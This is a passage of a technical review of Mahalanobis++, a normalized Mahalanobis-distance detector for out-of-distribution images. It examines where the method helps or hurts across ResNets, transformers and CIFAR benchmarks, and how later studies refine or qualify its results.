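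The pattern was different for the ResNet50, where Mahalanobis++ lowered the FPR on near-OOD images from 75.5% to 65.4% but raised it on far-OOD images from 32.2% to 43.0%. For the ResNet101, the FPR also fell on near-OOD images, from 73.1% to 58.7%, and rose on far-OOD images, from 27.7% to 33.4%, but the near-OOD improvement was large enough to lower the average. For the ResNet152, far-OOD detection stayed about the same.

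With the relative distance, the damage was greater. Normalization raised its average FPR on all three of these ResNets:

| Network | Relative distance | Normalized |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | 62.5% | 70.4% |
| ResNet101 | 55.6% | 66.8% |
| ResNet152 | 51.8% | 64.7% |

Again the loss came from the far-OOD sets, and near-OOD detection improved slightly. The only other networks on which normalization hurt the relative distance were the same two augreg ViTs, which lost less than a point each. Müller and Hein do not explain the ResNet results. On these networks, far-OOD images may differ from ID images in feature length, which normalization would hide. ResNets are older and less accurate than most of the other networks in the study, but they are still widely used, so the exception matters in practice.

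A fourth ResNet, ResNet50-supcon, distorts the average in the opposite direction. It was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which compares feature vectors by their direction and leaves their lengths largely free. The plain Mahalanobis detector did about as well as random guessing on it, with an FPR of 95.5%. Normalization reduced this to 44.5%, a gain of 51 points. The average gain across all 44 networks is about 7.5 points when calculated from the table's entries for single networks (the paper gives 7.6), and about 6.5 without ResNet50-supcon. The median gain is just under 6 points.

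The typical gain is somewhat smaller than the headline figure, but the improvement is not explained by one extreme case, ResNet50-supcon. Gains on the other networks varied a lot. The largest was 17.1 points, on the SwinV2-L, while the EVA02 networks gained between 1.2 and 4.5 points.

### Synthetic images

The 17 synthetic "unit tests" check the feature-norm explanation more directly, since short feature vectors may have caused the plain detector's failures on them. For three networks in the paper's main text, Mahalanobis++ reduces the number of failures from 5, 10 and 14 to zero.

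The appendix, with 39 networks, is less uniform. On average, the number of failed tests fell from about 9 to about 3, and the number of networks that passed every test rose from 4 to 19. But 20 networks still failed at least one test, and some still failed most of them:

| Network | Pretraining beyond ImageNet | Failures, plain | Failures, Mahalanobis++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXtV2-B | yes | 5 | 0 |
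| SwinV2-B | yes | 10 | 0 |
| ViT-B16, CLIP | yes | 14 | 0 |
| DeiT3-S16 | yes | 17 | 11 |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | no | 14 | 6 |
| ConvNeXt-B | no | 16 | 15 |
| DeiT3-B16 | no | 14 | 15 |
| ResNet50 | no | 0 | 1 |

The three examples in the main text were all pretrained on larger datasets, which seems to explain their results. With Mahalanobis++, 17 of the 21 networks in the appendix table with such pretraining passed every test, compared with two of the 18 trained only on ImageNet. The table omits five of the 44 networks, including both augreg ViTs whose average FPR rose with normalization.

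Normalization gives all feature vectors the same length, so short vectors cannot explain the remaining failures. In these cases, the feature vectors of the synthetic images must point in directions that the detector treats as typical of some class. This was evidently the main problem from the start for the ConvNeXt-B and the DeiT3-B16 without larger pretraining. Detectors that ignore the covariance may handle such images better. In 2023, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that an angle-based detector failed several unit tests on only 7 of 26 networks, and that it rejected every black, white and grey image on a ConvNeXt without larger pretraining. If broken or covered cameras are expected, it therefore makes sense to run these tests on the network in use before relying on Mahalanobis++.

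### CIFAR

With CIFAR-100 as ID data, Müller and Hein used eight networks and six OOD sets, including CIFAR-10, handwritten digits and textures. Normalization improved the Mahalanobis detector on all eight networks and lowered its average FPR from 52.5% to 44.1%. KNN averaged 50.9% and ViM 51.3%.

The average combines two groups of networks with very different results. On the five networks pretrained on ImageNet or ImageNet-21K, normalization lowered the mean FPR from about 37% to 28%, with a best result of 18.6% on a small ViT. On the three smaller ResNet-type networks, whose features separate the images poorly even after normalization, the mean FPR fell only from about 78% to 72%, and some other detector was slightly or clearly better on each. For example, NNguide had an FPR of 68.2% on a ResNet18, against 72.9% for Mahalanobis++.

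On CIFAR-10, normalizing the features lowered the Mahalanobis detector's average FPR over five networks from 33.8% to 24.5%. The best other detector was the energy score, with 27.1%. The pretrained networks had little room to improve because their FPR was already low. On a ViT, for example, it fell from 1.7% to 1.2%. The ResNet18 improved most, from 69.5% to 46.2%, but the energy score did better on it, with 39.2%.

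### The comparison with SSD+

SSD+, the contrastive method of Sehwag and colleagues, is the detector most similar to Mahalanobis++. It groups the training features into clusters and uses the cluster means in place of class means. Müller and Hein tested it on a ResNet-50 after 700 epochs of supervised contrastive training. Its FPR was between 65.7% and 67.8% with 100, 500 or 1,000 clusters. They compared this with the FPR of Mahalanobis++ on two other models, which was 18.4% on the large ConvNeXtV2 and 18.6% on the large EVA02.

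The gap of 47 points is weak evidence about the two detectors, because the networks differ in architecture, size, pretraining and accuracy. ResNet50-supcon is a fairer reference, since it matches the SSD+ network in architecture and type of training. With ResNet50-supcon, Mahalanobis++ had an FPR of 59.6% on NINCO, only about 6 points below the best SSD+ result, so most of the gap comes from the stronger networks. The comparison does support post-hoc detectors in general on practical grounds, because they can use the best network available.

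Comparing the detectors themselves requires running them on the same network. Sun and colleagues did this for KNN and SSD+ on a contrastively trained CIFAR-10 network, where KNN had the lower average FPR, 11.1% against 16.5%. Müller and Hein report a similar test in their appendix, with Mahalanobis++ in place of SSD+. On two contrastively trained ResNets with CIFAR-10 as ID data, Mahalanobis++ had the lower FPR both times, 18.6% against KNN's 19.5% and 17.6% against 22.5%. The plain Mahalanobis detector had an FPR of about 80% on both, so it appears to need normalization on networks trained this way.

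## What have later studies confirmed or corrected?

Müller and Hein presented Mahalanobis++ as a poster at ICML in July 2025. Other groups have since tested it on networks they chose themselves and confirmed that normalization usually improves the Mahalanobis detector. The size of the effect varied widely, since normalization raised the average false-positive rate (FPR) by 3 points on one network and lowered it by almost 39 on another. On many networks, a different kind of detector did better.

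### Adjusting the strength of normalization

Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz, in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection* (ICML 2026), asked whether dividing by the full norm is always the right choice. They divide each feature vector by a power of its norm:

$$\phi_\beta(x)=\frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|_2^{\,\beta}}$$

The new vector has the same direction and a norm of $\|\phi(x)\|_2^{1-\beta}$. Setting $\beta=0$ gives the plain detector and $\beta=1$ gives Mahalanobis++. If two feature vectors have norms of 10 and 20, the second becomes 1.4 times as long as the first with $\beta=0.5$, four times as long with $\beta=-1$, and half as long with $\beta=2$. Only these ratios matter, because the detector re-estimates the covariance after rescaling, so multiplying all features by one constant does not change the Mahalanobis distance.

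Janiak and colleagues tried values from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.25. The value with the lowest FPR varied widely between networks and between OOD test sets. A user who doesn't know what OOD images to expect can't find the best value by trial, so Janiak and colleagues looked for a rule that needs only ID images.

### Choosing the exponent from ID images

The rule combines two measurements of the training features, both repeated for every candidate $\beta$. The first is the local intrinsic dimensionality, which estimates in how many directions the features vary in the neighbourhood of an image. If $r_j$ is the distance from an image's features to their $j$-th nearest neighbour, the estimate is

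$$\mathrm{LID}(x)=-\Big[\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\log\frac{r_j}{r_k}\Big]^{-1},\qquad k=50.$$

In a high-dimensional space, most of a ball's volume lies close to its surface, so most of the 50 neighbours are almost as far away as the farthest one. The logarithms are then close to zero and the estimate is large. $m(\beta)$ is the average estimate over images.

The second measurement describes how unevenly the features spread around their class means. It takes the variances along the principal directions of the shared covariance matrix, sorts them from largest to smallest, and fits a straight line to their logarithms. A steep slope $s(\beta)$ means that variance falls off quickly from one direction to the next. The rule then uses the product

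$$P(\beta)=m(\beta)\,|s(\beta)|.$$

As $\beta$ increases, this product usually rises to a peak and then falls, though on some networks, such as certain ViTs, it falls and then rises. The rule averages the product's values at the two ends of the $\beta$ range and selects the $\beta$ between them whose product is farthest from that average.

Across different networks without normalization, a lower product goes with a lower FPR, and Janiak and colleagues report a correlation with a magnitude of about 0.85. Within a single network, however, the rule usually selects the highest product, which complicates its justification. They acknowledge that a relation between networks need not hold for one network as $\beta$ changes.

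To connect the two, they studied how much the logarithm of the Mahalanobis distance varies among ID images. This variation grew with $\beta$ on a ViT and shrank on BEiTv2 and CLIP networks, which fits the idea that different networks need different amounts of normalization. But even a formula with three coefficients fitted separately to each network correlated only moderately with this variation (median rank correlation 0.54), so the rule has to be judged mainly by its results.

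### Is the search worth it?

The main comparison tested 12 transformers, all fine-tuned on ImageNet, on the same five test sets that Müller and Hein used. The appendix covers 21 networks, some of which were never fine-tuned on ImageNet. The table gives the average FPR in percent.

| Detector and networks | β = 0 | β = 1 | Chosen β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis, 12 networks | 37.2 | 36.0 | 35.3 |
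| Mahalanobis, 21 networks | 40.4 | 37.6 | 37.2 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, 12 networks | 37.2 | 36.1 | 35.8 |
| Relative Mahalanobis, 21 networks | 38.3 | 37.5 | 37.3 |

Full normalization helped on 10 of the 12 networks. The two exceptions were the base and large augreg ViTs pretrained on ImageNet-21K, where it raised the FPR by 3.0 and 2.9 points. Müller and Hein had found losses of similar size on their augreg ViTs, so this exception is now well supported.

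The same two networks account for most of the adjustable version's gain over Mahalanobis++. On both, the chosen $\beta$ brought the FPR back to about the level of the plain detector. On the other ten, the adjustable version improved on Mahalanobis++ by an average of only 0.2 points. Picking the better of $\beta=0$ and $\beta=1$ for each network would give an average FPR of 35.5%, almost the same as with the full search. The feature norms of the training images might be enough to make that choice, since regular norms distinguished the augreg networks from the others.

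No fixed $\beta$ is best for every network, but for most of these networks 1 was close enough. The $\beta$ chosen by the search did worse than $\beta=1$ on six of the 21 networks. On the large EVA02, it gave an FPR of 40.2%, compared with 37.8% for Mahalanobis++ and 37.0% for the plain detector.

Tuning $\beta$ takes a moderate amount of computation. For every candidate value, the user must transform the features, estimate the covariance and search for neighbours, but all of this happens before deployment, and scoring a new image takes no longer. Tuning is most useful if near-OOD images are the main concern. It lowered the average FPR from 59.0% to 57.8% on the two near-OOD sets, but only from 20.6% to 20.2% on the three far-OOD sets.

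### Why was the benefit smaller than in the original test?

Normalization lowered the average FPR by 1.2 points on these 12 networks, against about 7.5 on Müller and Hein's 44. The choice of networks probably explains most of the difference. Mahalanobis++ had a similar average FPR on both sets, 36.0% on the 12 and 34.9% on the 44. But the detector without normalization did much better on the 12, with 37.2% instead of 42.5%, so normalization had less room to improve it.

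All the newer networks are transformers. The original set also included convolutional networks and the SwinV2 models on which the plain detector did very badly. Where the two studies overlap, they mostly agree, for example on the small gains for EVA02.

How much normalization helps also depends on fine-tuning. On the nine networks outside the main comparison, it lowered the FPR by an average of 4.7 points. The largest drop, from 43.6% to 29.8%, was on a BEiTv2 whose last training stage used ImageNet-21K instead of ImageNet. The average of 1.2 points is therefore a fair estimate for transformers with ordinary ImageNet fine-tuning, but too low for image classifiers in general.

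### Using the distances to all classes

Mahalanobis++ keeps only the distance to the nearest class and ignores the other 999. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, noticed that these contain information as well. An ID image is usually close to one class and far from all the others, so its distances vary a lot from class to class. An OOD image tends to be fairly far from every class, and its distances vary less. They therefore add the variance of the distances to the confidence score:

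$$S(x)=-\min_c d_c(x)+\alpha\,\operatorname{Var}_c\big[d_c(x)\big]$$

The distances $d_c$ are those of Mahalanobis++, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the new term.

Their theoretical argument relies on neural collapse, the tendency of networks trained for a long time to pack each class tightly around its mean and to space the class means equally far apart. In the ideal case, an ID image lies exactly on its class mean, and all $C$ class means are a distance $K$ apart. One squared distance is 0 and the other $C-1$ are $K^2$, so their variance is $(C-1)K^4/C^2$. For an image equally far from every class mean, the variance is zero.

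A thousand points can all be equally far apart only in a space of at least 999 dimensions. A ViT-B's features have 768 dimensions, so the argument applies less well to it. The gains in AUC over Mahalanobis++ fit this: 1.2 points on a ResNet-50 with 2,048 dimensions, 1.2 on a Swin-B with 1,024, and 0.3 on the ViT-B. But these are only three networks, and other differences between them could explain the smaller gain on the ViT-B.

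Kim and Yoon also tested each ingredient without the other. These are the average FPRs over the three networks and the five ImageNet test sets:

| Features | Nearest distance only | With variance term |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 62.9% | 52.3% |
| Normalized | 47.4% | 44.7% |

Normalization and the variance term each help when added separately, but normalization helps more. With normalized features, adding the variance term lowers the FPR by another 2.7 points. Without the nearest distance, the variance term is nearly useless, with an FPR of 88.9%.

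The averages hide large differences between the networks:

| Network | Mahalanobis | Mahalanobis++ | MahaVar |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 83.9% | 45.1% | 41.3% |
| Swin-B | 56.3% | 48.3% | 44.5% |
| ViT-B | 48.4% | 48.9% | 48.5% |

The ResNet-50 result is surprising because normalization raised the average FPR on a ResNet50 from 49.5% to 52.0% in Müller and Hein's test, but here it cut the average by 39 points on the same test sets. The ResNet architecture alone therefore does not make normalization fail. One likely reason for the different results is that the two networks were trained differently, since the plain detector's results on them already differed widely.

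The way Kim and Yoon keep the covariance matrix easy to invert may also contribute. They add 0.001 to the variance in every direction, with and without normalization. Normalized vectors have length 1, so their variances add up to at most 1, an average of less than 0.0005 across the 2,048 directions of a ResNet-50. The added constant is more than twice that average, so it makes the detector treat all directions much more equally. It has far less effect on the original features because they are much longer.

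Some of the apparent benefit of normalization could thus come from a flatter covariance. In line with this, Euclidean distance did almost as well in their tests as Mahalanobis distance on normalized features (average AUC 87.4% against 87.8%).

MahaVar also loses a practical advantage of Mahalanobis++, which needs no OOD examples for tuning. Kim and Yoon chose $\alpha$ using validation images from OpenImages-O, a source that also appears in the test. On the ResNet-50, raising $\alpha$ from its best value of 0.05 to 0.2 lowered the validation AUC from 92.8% to 89.3%. A version that uses a ratio and has no $\alpha$ did slightly better on the ResNet-50, with an FPR of 40.0%, which suggests that the tuning may be avoidable.

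On CIFAR-100 with a ResNet-18, the plain detector had an FPR of 90.7%, Mahalanobis++ had 70.3%, and MahaVar had 68.0%, the lowest of all the methods compared. On CIFAR-10, their FPRs were 66.5%, 49.6% and 45.6%, but the energy score did better, with 39.8%. Müller and Hein had seen the same pattern on their ResNet18.

### Comparisons across training methods

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025) compared 22 existing detection scores in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They did not propose a score, so they had no new method of their own to favor. Their main tests used four collections of small images as ID data: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with 20 broad classes, and TinyImageNet. The networks were fine-tuned ViTs and VGG-13s, an older convolutional design. The VGG-13s were trained with three methods that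 add a confidence estimate or an option to abstain.

A later study replaced the false positive rate with a measure of how many wrong answers and out-of-distribution images a detector lets through, averaged over all thresholds. It then used statistical tests to find which detectors tied for first place in each setting.

Normalization improved the Mahalanobis detector in 93% of the comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on ViTs, but Mahalanobis++ was rarely in the leading group. On VGG-13, the energy score and the highest class score were strongest for OOD images similar to the ID data, while methods such as NNguide did best on very different images. On the ViTs, most of the leading detectors use a residual, as ViM does.

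The results were different on ImageNet, in tests of 47 pretrained networks on eight OOD sets. Mahalanobis++ beat the plain Mahalanobis detector in 83% of the 376 combinations of network and OOD set. It was the best of 21 detectors in 34% of the combinations, more often than any other, while the plain detector was best in 6%.

Mahalanobis++ was most often the best detector, but NNguide was closer to the best on average. For each combination, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier calculated how much higher each detector's error was than the best detector's. On their scale, the average gap was 16.0 for the plain Mahalanobis detector, 7.2 for Mahalanobis++ and 4.6 for NNguide. Mahalanobis++ was the best single choice for the ViTs, Swins and ConvNeXts, with average gaps between 0.9 and 2.2. From these figures, its average gap on the remaining 27 networks must have been about 11.5. Sixteen of those were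 ResNet-50s with different training recipes, and the others included EfficientNets, DenseNets and a VGG.

This qualifies Müller and Hein's finding that Mahalanobis++ had the lowest average error of all detectors. That average depends on the mix of models, and theirs included many modern transformers and ConvNeXts but few ResNets. The newer comparison also has weaknesses, since its OOD sets include the heavily contaminated Places dataset and it fitted the detectors on 100 training images per class rather than the full training set. Still, in both studies Mahalanobis++ is a strong choice for modern architectures but a risky one for older convolutional networks.

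Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also tried to predict from the training features alone which detectors would suit a network. They used eight measurements of neural collapse to produce a shortlist of about eight detectors. A predictor trained on VGG-13 worked well on ResNet-18. On ImageNet, the best detector on its shortlists was on average 1.05 above the best overall, only slightly better than the 1.25 for random shortlists of the same length. Like the rule for $\beta$, this shows that ID features contain some information about which detector will work, but so far not enough to replace a test with OOD images.

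### Is distance in feature space the right question?

A more basic objection applies to all these detectors. In *Position*, presented at the same conference as *Mahalanobis++*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argued that a classifier trained only on ID classes cannot be expected to recognize OOD images. A network trained to tell cats from dogs needs only features that separate the two. An airplane may happen to have features typical of one class, so the network places it near that class even though it looks nothing like a cat or a dog. Conversely, an unusual photo of a dog may lie far from both classes and still be ID. A feature-based detector tests whether an image's features are atypical, which is different from testing whether the image is OOD.

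*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) describes two ways that detectors that measure distance in feature space fail. Either the features don't distinguish OOD images from ID images, or they do but the detector measures distance in an unsuitable way. Usually only a few directions in feature space are useful for detection, and these depend on the OOD images, which the detector has never seen.

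Normalization doesn't help with the first problem. If the network gives an airplane features like a cat's, rescaling them can't separate the two, and it discards the features' length, which might have differed.

Mahalanobis++ solves part of the second problem. Some of the plain detector's errors came from describing the ID features poorly, with one covariance matrix for classes of very different spread. This description can be improved using only ID images, and the large gains on networks such as the SwinV2-B show that doing so was worthwhile.

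The rest of the second problem remains, as the results on normalization show. On Müller and Hein's ResNet50, the same normalization improved near-OOD detection and worsened far-OOD detection. The best $\beta$ also changed with the OOD set. When Janiak and colleagues computed the distance from only some of the principal directions, some networks needed only a few, while a ViT pretrained on ImageNet-21K did best with mainly low-variance directions. No single way of measuring distance can be right in all these cases.

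Even the benefit of the inverse covariance matrix is uncertain. In *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026), Li and colleagues found that detection improved when they moved the covariance towards the identity matrix, which weights all directions equally. This agrees with Kim and Yoon's strong results with their large added constant. It fits less well with Müller and Hein's tests, in which Mahalanobis++ clearly beat detectors that ignore the covariance. However, those detectors used angles or nearest neighbours, so the tests did not isolate the effect of the matrix. A direct test would vary only how close the covariance in Mahalanobis++ is to the identity.

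The objection shows that some errors are unavoidable, but not how many. With a good network the number can be fairly small, as the large ConvNeXtV2's result on NINCO shows. Errors in the test data can also be mistaken for a fundamental limitation. *Decodable but Not Detectable* describes a benchmark whose OOD set mistakenly included a training class. Correcting this raised the AUC from 32.6% to 91.1%.

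The argument is also strongest for networks that have learned only from the ID labels. A network pretrained on 21,000 classes had to distinguish many things that the 1,000 ImageNet labels don't cover, so it is less likely to confuse an unfamiliar object with a familiar one. Li and colleagues reply that larger models and more data do not change what the detector measures. That is correct, but better features can make this measurement a more reliable sign of whether an input is OOD. Results on the synthetic images suggest this, since with Mahalanobis++, networks with larger pretraining passed every test far more often than those trained on ImageNet alone.
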